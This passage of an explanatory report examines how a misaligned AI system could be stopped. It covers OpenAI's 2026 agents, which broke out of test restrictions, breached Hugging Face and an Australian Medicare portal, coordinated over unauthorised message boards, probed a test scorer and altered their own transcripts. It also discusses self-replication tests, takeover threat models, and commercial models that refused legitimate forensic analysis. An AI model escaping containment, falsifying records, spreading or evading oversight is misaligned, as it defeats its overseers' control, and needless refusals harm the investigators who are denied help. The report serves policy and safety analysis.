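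Small attacks would also have to be repeated for as long as the attacker wanted the delay to last. Suppose each attack delayed Calder by six months and had a 5% chance of starting a war. A three-year delay would take six attacks, and the chance that at least one of them started a war would be about 26%.

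## Shutting down a misaligned system that can still be located

A misaligned system is easiest to stop while people know which computers it runs on and someone who controls those computers is willing to switch it off. Nobody then has to attack a data centre, but people still have to notice the behaviour, trace it to the system, find someone with the authority to stop it, cut its access to computers and networks, and check that no copy remains.

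If Calder's system began breaking into other companies' servers, a careful Calder could do nearly all of the shutdown itself. Outsiders would have to push a careless Calder to act, and would have to work around a hostile one. The table shows whose cooperation they would need.

| Step | Careless developer | Hostile developer | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the behaviour | Its staff, or the victims | Victims and whistleblowers | Victims and intelligence services |
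| Trace it | Staff who will share their records | Police, and companies whose services the system used | The foreign government and companies there |
| Order a stop | Managers, or a regulator | A court | The foreign government |
| Cut access | The developer's engineers | Cloud, network and power companies | The same kinds of company, under foreign orders |
| Check for copies | Staff and outside inspectors | Investigators with seized records | Inspectors whom the foreign government admits |

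### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and using other programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another, but they got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion but that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, then told the public the next day. Some accounts, such as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, date the attack from 9 July because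 Hugging Face's timeline includes earlier actions by the agents.

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

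The second breach involved a single agent and took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures and no patients' medical histories. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September.

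| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI links it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| From breach to discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |

Most of the difference comes from whether each victim detected the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it and announced it publicly, so OpenAI could compare its own records with a public report. Australia's systems detected nothing, and nobody outside OpenAI was looking for an explanation.

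### Recognising the danger

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the July attack. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

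Two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the right test, but they misjudged how serious it was. One team had observed the message board in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the misjudgment happened partly because the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the board or did not appreciate what it meant.

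OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate of its own system, made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the system examines the agents' written reasoning, and some agents had written that their actions were probably unauthorised. But Calder's founders might not pay for such monitoring or read its alerts, in which case outsiders would see only the damage, and only if the victim noticed it.

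Even good records can be unreliable, because agents can alter them. METR found that the agents had researched ways to change the transcripts of their own work, and had managed to change small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A system trying to avoid a shutdown would have more reason to falsify its records than agents trying to get a good test score. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a second set of records on machines that the agents cannot reach, though the agents in this case reached many machines that OpenAI had meant to keep from them.

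### Tracing the attack to its source

Hugging Face could repair its own systems without knowing who had attacked them. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These repairs protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. Over the following six days, OpenAI's agents again targeted OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

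Investigators linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI only when the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to files that the agents had saved on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

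A developer that refused to compare records could have delayed this for a long time. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and police could have demanded logs from the other companies whose services the agents had used. They would have needed a separate request for each company and each country where it kept records. If Calder were abroad and its government did not want to help, investigators might suspect Calder for months without being able to prove it.

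Strict safeguards on commercial AI models can slow the people cleaning up after an attack. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attackers, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Commercial developers could arrange access in advance for investigators whose identity they have checked.

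### Finding someone who can order a stop

Within a developer, this step should be the easiest, because managers can end a test whenever they like. In June, however, OpenAI's on-call staff acted as though they needed a special reason to stop the run. The company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert.

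This rule will cause more unnecessary pauses. Suppose a monitor watches a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day, about four an hour, and have half an hour to clear each one. A company in a hurry would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Outsiders would therefore need to see how often Calder had paused work, as well as its emergency plan, to judge whether the plan was serious.

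When managers refuse to act, somebody else needs the authority to overrule them. If Calder rents its computers, the cloud provider could suspend its account, probably on the grounds that the system was breaking into other people's servers. If Calder owns its data centre, a court could order the company to stop and send police to enforce the order. Police could have the electricity cut off, but they would need help from Calder's engineers to find the system, because the engineers might be the only people who know which machines it runs on. Abroad, the same steps depend on a foreign government, which may agree quickly if the system is damaging hospitals in its own country, but less quickly if the victims are in a rival country.

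The Medicare case shows how slowly a warning can reach the people with authority, even in a government that wants to act. OpenAI sent its notice to Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The agent had finished its task long before then, but if it had still been active, it would have had more than a week before any of them could respond.

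### Cutting access and looking for copies

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. They stopped the test, prevented it from restarting, and temporarily blocked all outbound network access for the research workloads.

Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down and that its weights were locked away. On 25 July, the company ended all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. But on 29 July, nine days after the discovery, staff found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version for several days even though the whole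 company was working on the response with help from outside experts.

Finding every copy of a misaligned model is hard even when each copy is likely to be found. Suppose Calder has 100 copies of a model on its systems, and its staff have an independent 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each one. Developers could make the search more reliable by keeping fewer copies and a register of where each one is, but they have to do this before the emergency.

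Removing a model may also leave behind things it has made. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. The second model had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If investigators had deleted every copy of the first model but left this material in place, OpenAI would still have had a security problem.

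Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check the result. OpenAI kept the affected weights in restricted storage, which is reasonable because researchers may need to study the model to learn why it misbehaved. But outsiders have to trust that the storage is secure and that the list of copies is complete. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. METR's investigation was more independent, but it did not cover OpenAI's repairs because OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions METR could examine. A hostile Calder could also secretly keep a copy, since nobody can yet verify deletion.

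### How far these cases apply

Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, the earliest of which took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which large developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or made up results. These figures depend on how hard each developer looks for incidents and how much it publishes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that didn't search its records would not have found such a breach.

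The two OpenAI cases tested shutdown under favourable conditions. The agents were trying to finish a task or pass a test, and as far as investigators know, none was trying to gain lasting independence. Much of the activity around Hugging Face died down when their test runs ended. A system trying to keep running would have reason to behave well while people were watching and to copy itself elsewhere before doing anything conspicuous. Once it had spread to many computers, the steps described here would no longer be enough.

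OpenAI also cooperated once it knew. It stopped the agents, shared evidence with its victim, published a long report and postponed some of its training. The delays of 2026 occurred even though the developer had security staff, money and a reputation to protect, so delays at a careless developer would usually be longer. Better preparation could shorten them, and several governments and companies have started preparing.

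### Making developers report incidents

A developer can deal with an incident without telling anyone. According to Fortune (2026), outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September, after Reuters had published the story, that its agents had taken over wiki sites in this way. If the inference is right, the shutdown worked, but other website operators and developers lost a chance to learn from the incident before the July attack.

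California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed some files might not count. The deadline also doesn't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 15 days of discovery, its deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, and the government would still have waited up to 69 days instead of 83.

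Such a deadline could even reward a careless developer, because the countdown never begins if the company does not search its records. Calder would have more reason to look if the law also required it to keep records of its agents' actions and search them regularly for signs of a breach.

Australia is considering a reporting duty of its own. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review creates no new duty and sets no starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, though headlines described the safeguards as mandatory. Ministers plan to bring in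 AI safety legislation in 2027.

The Australian government is also studying options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing criminal laws against unauthorised intrusion. Those laws fit a human hacker better than a company whose agent did something nobody asked for, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent. A failure-to-prevent offence could instead punish a developer for not taking reasonable precautions, which is much closer to recklessness.

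Heavy penalties may lead a company that expects prosecution to avoid investigating or to keep outsiders away. METR acknowledges a mild form of this problem. It wanted developers to keep inviting independent researchers after serious incidents, and says this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its report's conclusions. METR has since called on companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent experts lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A law requiring such investigations would make researchers less dependent on invitations, which would matter most at a company like Calder that would be unlikely to invite them.

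### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Reporting laws apply only within a country's borders, but an AI agent can act beyond them. An American system that disrupted a Chinese hospital could look like an attack by the American government. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) says the countries also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

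Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

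Each government would first have to learn about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

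A breach like the one in Australia would lead to a warning under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because the agent did little damage. A low threshold would produce many more warnings, and each might reveal something about what a country's most advanced systems can do. If governments were also threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, as MAIM proposes, an honest warning could give the other side a reason to attack. Triolo says the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability will depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

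If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have used the channel to warn Beijing until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because OpenAI did not know before then. Beijing could have used the channel sooner to ask whether an American system was responsible. But if American officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July, the company might have sincerely answered no. China would then have had evidence pointing to American computers and an official denial that turned out to be false. To avoid this, American officials would have to say that they did not know yet, and Chinese officials would have to believe them. If Calder kept poor records of what its agents had done, officials would face the same uncertainty for much longer.

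## Fighting a misaligned system that has spread

If Calder's system had copied itself to computers in many countries, shutting down Calder's own machines would not stop it. Defenders would not know how many copies existed, and the system could make new ones while they removed the old ones.

Suppose each copy makes one new copy every five days. If defenders remove copies after four days on average, each leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and 1,000 copies shrink to about 100 in ten generations. If removal takes ten days, each leaves two successors, and 1,000 copies grow to about a million in ten generations. Detection times in 2026 fell on both sides of the five-day threshold. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed some agent activity on 28 July that had begun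 three days earlier, while OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach.

### What spreading requires

A million copies of a frontier model would need about 16 million H100s, at 16 per copy. An escaped system would run short of suitable chips long before it made that many copies. A smaller model could run on cheaper, more common machines, but it would usually be less capable.

A system needs more than chips to spread. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, breaks self-replication into separate abilities, including obtaining the model's weights, running them on new computers, and acquiring the money or computing power to keep going. The system would then have to keep control of the machines it had reached.

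A misaligned system that has spread could rent the machines it needs or steal time on them. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, one copy on 16 chips costs $768 a day, and 1,000 copies cost about $280 million a year. The system might earn some of that through fraud or paid work, but it would need accounts in somebody's name, and cloud and payment companies can check their customers. Stolen computing power costs the system nothing, but the chips' owner is paying for the electricity and probably wants to use them.

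Copying can also attract attention. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks that sending about 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every new break-in would almost certainly expose a system before it got out of hand. This is a good argument for an ordinary office, but it is weaker for the data centres that train or serve AI models, which have the right chips and where staff routinely move files of that size.

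Over a longer period the system would need upkeep, because chips fail, owners wipe their machines, and power stations need fuel and repairs. If it still depended on people for this upkeep, it could not destroy the economy around it without eventually destroying itself. But it could do enormous harm before its hardware wore out, and a misaligned system might not plan that far ahead.

### What tests of self-replication have found

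AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The report adds that the improvements appeared only in controlled, simplified environments, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also says that these tests do not represent real-world use. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

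*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, reports another steep rise in newer tests. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose within a year from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. In one trial, an openly available model spread through a chain of four machines on three continents without human help. Palisade's tests differ from AISI's, so the 81% is not directly comparable with AISI's 60%.

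Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concludes that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly is less alarmed because the researchers put weaknesses in the target machines and told the models to copy themselves. He expects the models to do much worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, though apparently not to establish themselves there. This weakens part of O'Reilly's objection. The main remaining doubt is whether a large model could find enough chips and stay hidden on them, which neither set of tests settles.

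### A nuclear pulse

Defenders would normally begin with local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers which options would remain if a system had spread worldwide and threatened an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examines three candidate measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

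The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which starts with a very short burst that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. The field on the ground peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. A slower part of the pulse can damage the electricity grid.

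It is very uncertain whether this would disable an escaped system. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, and Vermeer suspects large computing facilities are especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore fail to damage the machines defenders most wanted to destroy while ruining equipment in less protected buildings. He thinks nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse.

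Coverage is another problem. One explosion produces a field above 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The attacker would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and surviving copies could move in the meantime.

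The attack would harm every bystander who relied on the power, communications or computers in the affected area. It would damage hospitals and water systems, as well as the equipment people needed to fight any surviving copies of the system. If the system had shielded machines or backups, the attack could leave it in a stronger position than its opponents.

An American president could order the attack without another government's consent. But other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding over or near their territory, and would probably take this for a first strike unless the United States warned them and gave a believable explanation. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is a viable option. Defenders could instead cut the power to the data centres that held the copies, if they knew which ones those were. Otherwise they would have to black out a large part of the world in the hope of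 hitting the right machines.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from making more copies of itself and coordinating existing ones. The shutdown would not remove any copies, but it would give people a chance to do so by other means.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. The internet consists of many separate networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies withdrew that information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Defenders could also disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Or they could physically disconnect the undersea cables and the exchange points, the buildings where networks join.

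| Method | Who would have to act | Why some traffic might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States | The system might set up routes through smaller networks |
| Disable the directory | The 12 organisations that run its root servers | Other servers keep copies of the records, and software can use numerical addresses |
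| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Disabling the directory looks like the easiest option for the United States to arrange, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters there. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored records expired. But people need names far more than software does, so the measure could cut off the public while barely affecting the misaligned system.

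Physical disconnection would be harder for a system to get round. Vermeer considers it impossible to shut down the whole internet this way in the time available, because there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

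A partial shutdown would hinder copying more than coordination. Over a surviving link of 10 megabits per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to send, but a short instruction to another copy would still arrive almost at once. Slowing the links could therefore give defenders time to catch up with the spread, though existing copies could still work together.

The damage from an internet shutdown would grow every day. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces all rely on the internet, and the people hunting for copies would have to organise their work without it. No single authority could order a complete shutdown. The US government could pressure American companies, but it would need foreign governments and companies to act at the same time, which is unlikely unless they had already agreed on a plan.

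### Sending AI against the escaped system

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI programs, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the escaped system. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the system and delete them.

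Vermin would only need to occupy the same machines as the system, not recognise it, but they would have to keep adapting as it tried to remove them. Designers would want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the system might discover the switch and use it. Vermeer suggests that desperate defenders might leave out the switch and worry about removing the vermin later, in which case the owners of the computers would still have vermin on their machines after the system was gone.

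Hunters would have to be both capable and controllable, and Vermeer is unsure this is possible. A hunter kept within strict limits might lose to an opponent that had none, while one with enough freedom to win might itself get out of control. But a hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the escaped system would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

A hunter that deleted most of the copies might still not stop the spread. If it deleted 99% of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten doubled every five days, there would be 1,000 again in about 33 days. Calder could help by giving defenders a copy of the weights, so that they knew what to look for. A careless developer would probably agree to this once the danger was clear, but a hostile one might refuse.

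Vermeer thinks AI tools that hunt the misaligned system are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. They would also do less direct damage. Any government or company with a capable enough model could launch them quickly, because it would not technically need anyone else's cooperation. But an American tool that entered Chinese military or hospital computers would look like an American cyberattack. Computer owners could instead install the tool themselves, as they do antivirus software, but it would then miss the machines of anyone who refused or did not know about it.

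Vermeer would send in AI tools first, then restrict the internet to keep surviving copies from spreading, and use the pulse only as a last resort. The tools would go first because they also travel over the internet, and any copies they had not reached before the shutdown would be much harder to reach afterwards. He doubts that even this combination would be enough. He sees more promise in fast local and national responses that governments have planned together in advance, but RAND's exercises suggest that American officials would begin without such a plan.

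### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Across the four runs, current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places and analysts filled the rest. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

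Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had made no demands, and nobody knew their goals.

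In the first turn, players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly prepare for war with China and form a close technical partnership with it at the same time.

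A wrong guess would do harm in either direction. Mobilising against China if it was innocent would waste the days when cooperation could do most to slow the system, while sharing details of American networks with China if it was responsible would help the attacker. Players in the exercise were told the answer after a week, but real officials might have to wait longer, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July.

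Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could take these steps while investigators worked, though isolating the wrong data centre could cut off a hospital or a bank.

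### What the players found missing

Many players thought the government lacked the means to respond to such an attack, and that a rogue AI that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to defeat. They wanted a team that could quickly capture and study a copy of the system, find out where it came from, and judge whether somebody had released it deliberately. Most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so players thought the government might need a standing arrangement with them. Because the agents would not communicate, players also wanted to better understand what such a system might be trying to achieve.

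Players in every run wanted to switch off infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Private companies own most of these systems, and foreign companies make many of them. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an AI that controlled a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. Others worried about security and civil rights, because a switch that lets a government disable cars and drones could be attacked or abused.

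In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer later judged unpromising. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Only one group raised the need for communications that the AI could not have compromised, although every group's plan depended on talking to companies and allies.

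Every group wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. The channel that Washington and Beijing are now setting up might meet that need if it is working before a crisis begins. Groups found it harder to agree on the public's role. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

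These results are better evidence of what officials would lack than of what would work. The players could not use the capabilities they asked for, and they faced an opponent that had already spread almost everywhere. RAND plans further runs in which players have some of the missing tools, which would be a more useful test.

### Whether aligned AI could protect everyone else

Defenders might have much better AI of their own, because careful developers might already have built powerful aligned systems, meaning systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that such a defence may still fail. Seth Herd, commenting on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, recommends Byrnes's essay for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the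 biggest risk.

Aligned systems could lose to a weaker misaligned system if it started a nuclear war. It might only have to convince one government that another had attacked, and would not have to defeat the aligned systems or take control of a missile. The war could destroy the data centres, power stations and people that the defence relied on.

The attacker can also choose its target. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* lists food and water supplies, nuclear power plants, biological weapons and self-driving cars among the things an AI might turn against people. Suppose the escaped system has 1% of the world's AI chips, and the defenders have 30% and spread them evenly over 100 kinds of target. Each kind then gets 0.3% of the world's chips for its defense, and the system can attack any one of them with more than three times as many.

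Restraint also puts the defenders at a disadvantage. An aligned system that respects the law and its owners' wishes would have to ask before entering other people's computers, disabling a factory or closing a port, and the people it asked might take days to decide, while the escaped system could act at once. Defenders could give their own AI more freedom, but they would face the same problem as with Vermeer's hunters.

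Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they came to outnumber people, had more resources and worked together. Once aligned systems exist, they could be numerous too, which could help people fight the misaligned ones.

### The case for the defenders

The number of copies each side can run depends on how many chips it has, and the defenders should start with far more. If Calder's system seized 10,000 H100s, it could run about 625 copies. A coalition with a million H100s could run 62,500. The defenders could also buy more chips openly, while the system would have to steal them or get them through fake customers.

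It would also help if careful companies had equally capable models months before Calder did, because they could use those models to find and repair weaknesses in important software before Calder's system could exploit them. If Calder were the leader, its system would find the weaknesses first, and defenders would be using weaker models to repair them.

Defenders also lawfully control the things an escaped system needs, such as cloud accounts, software updates and electricity. The system would have to do everything in secret or by deception, which is slower and risks discovery.

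Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, add that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Some defences may therefore hold however clever the attacker is, including cryptography and rules requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If a system had a one-in-ten chance of persuading any one person, its chance of persuading all three people in a group would be one in 1,000, provided each decided independently.

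*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports this approach because it could protect people from anyone's AI, including systems that a careless developer had released. But the paper points out that human attackers have already defeated several of the recommended safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached computers that weren't connected to the internet, and even the best encryption fails if an attacker tricks someone into giving up the key. It is also doubtful that the three decisions are independent, since one convincing forgery could mislead everyone who had to approve the action.

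The first escaped systems might also be fairly weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons a system might act before it was likely to win. It might expect its developer to delete it, and so prefer even a small chance of success to waiting, or it might misjudge its own strength. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about models that know they will be replaced within months. Failed attempts would give defenders practice and might persuade governments to prepare. They could also kill many people, and a weak system's failed attempt would be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

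### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders would have enough time. Inspecting and repairing the world's infrastructure could take years, so *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes the RAND approach as unsuitable for fast or even moderately fast gains in AI capability. Defenders can assume that each new system will meet defences built with the previous system's help only if they expect gradual progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

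The two sides also disagree about how much a lead in chips would help. A hundredfold lead would disappear if the escaped system made its algorithms a hundred times as efficient and the defenders made no progress on theirs. At the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI team uses, this would take more than four years, and the defenders would be improving their algorithms too. In an intelligence explosion it might take much less time. A lead in chips also helps more against attacks on computer networks than against a new disease. Defenders can move their AI to wherever a network attack appears, but against a disease they would still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

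Another premise is that people would allow drastic measures. Lawful control of networks and power stations is useful only if those in charge act before the system has spread too far. RAND's players had the authority to recommend almost anything, but they could not agree on a response until they knew who had attacked. Drastic measures might work in the early stages of a spread, but they would be hardest to justify then. The threat may not be visible at that point, so officials may hesitate even if, as optimists tend to assume, a visible threat would prompt them to act.

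Finally, the case for the defenders assumes that their own AI is aligned. Calder's founders believed their system was safe, and a more careful company could make the same mistake even if it had better reasons for its belief. If its system were also misaligned, giving that system more chips and access to critical networks would increase the danger.

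## Who may stop a developer, and by what right

A government may have the means to stop Calder without having the right to use them. Its action could be illegal, or it could be illegitimate, meaning that the people affected have no good reason to accept it. An action can be one without being the other. Calder, for example, could obey every American law while exposing foreigners to a danger they never accepted. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of civilians in Kosovo, without authorisation from the UN Security Council, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate.

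A government can use domestic law to stop a developer on its own territory if its legislature has granted the powers. If the developer is in another country, the government has to contend with the UN Charter.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, list three exceptions in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. A state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate. A state that claims self-defence must justify its action to the Security Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the burden falls entirely on that state.

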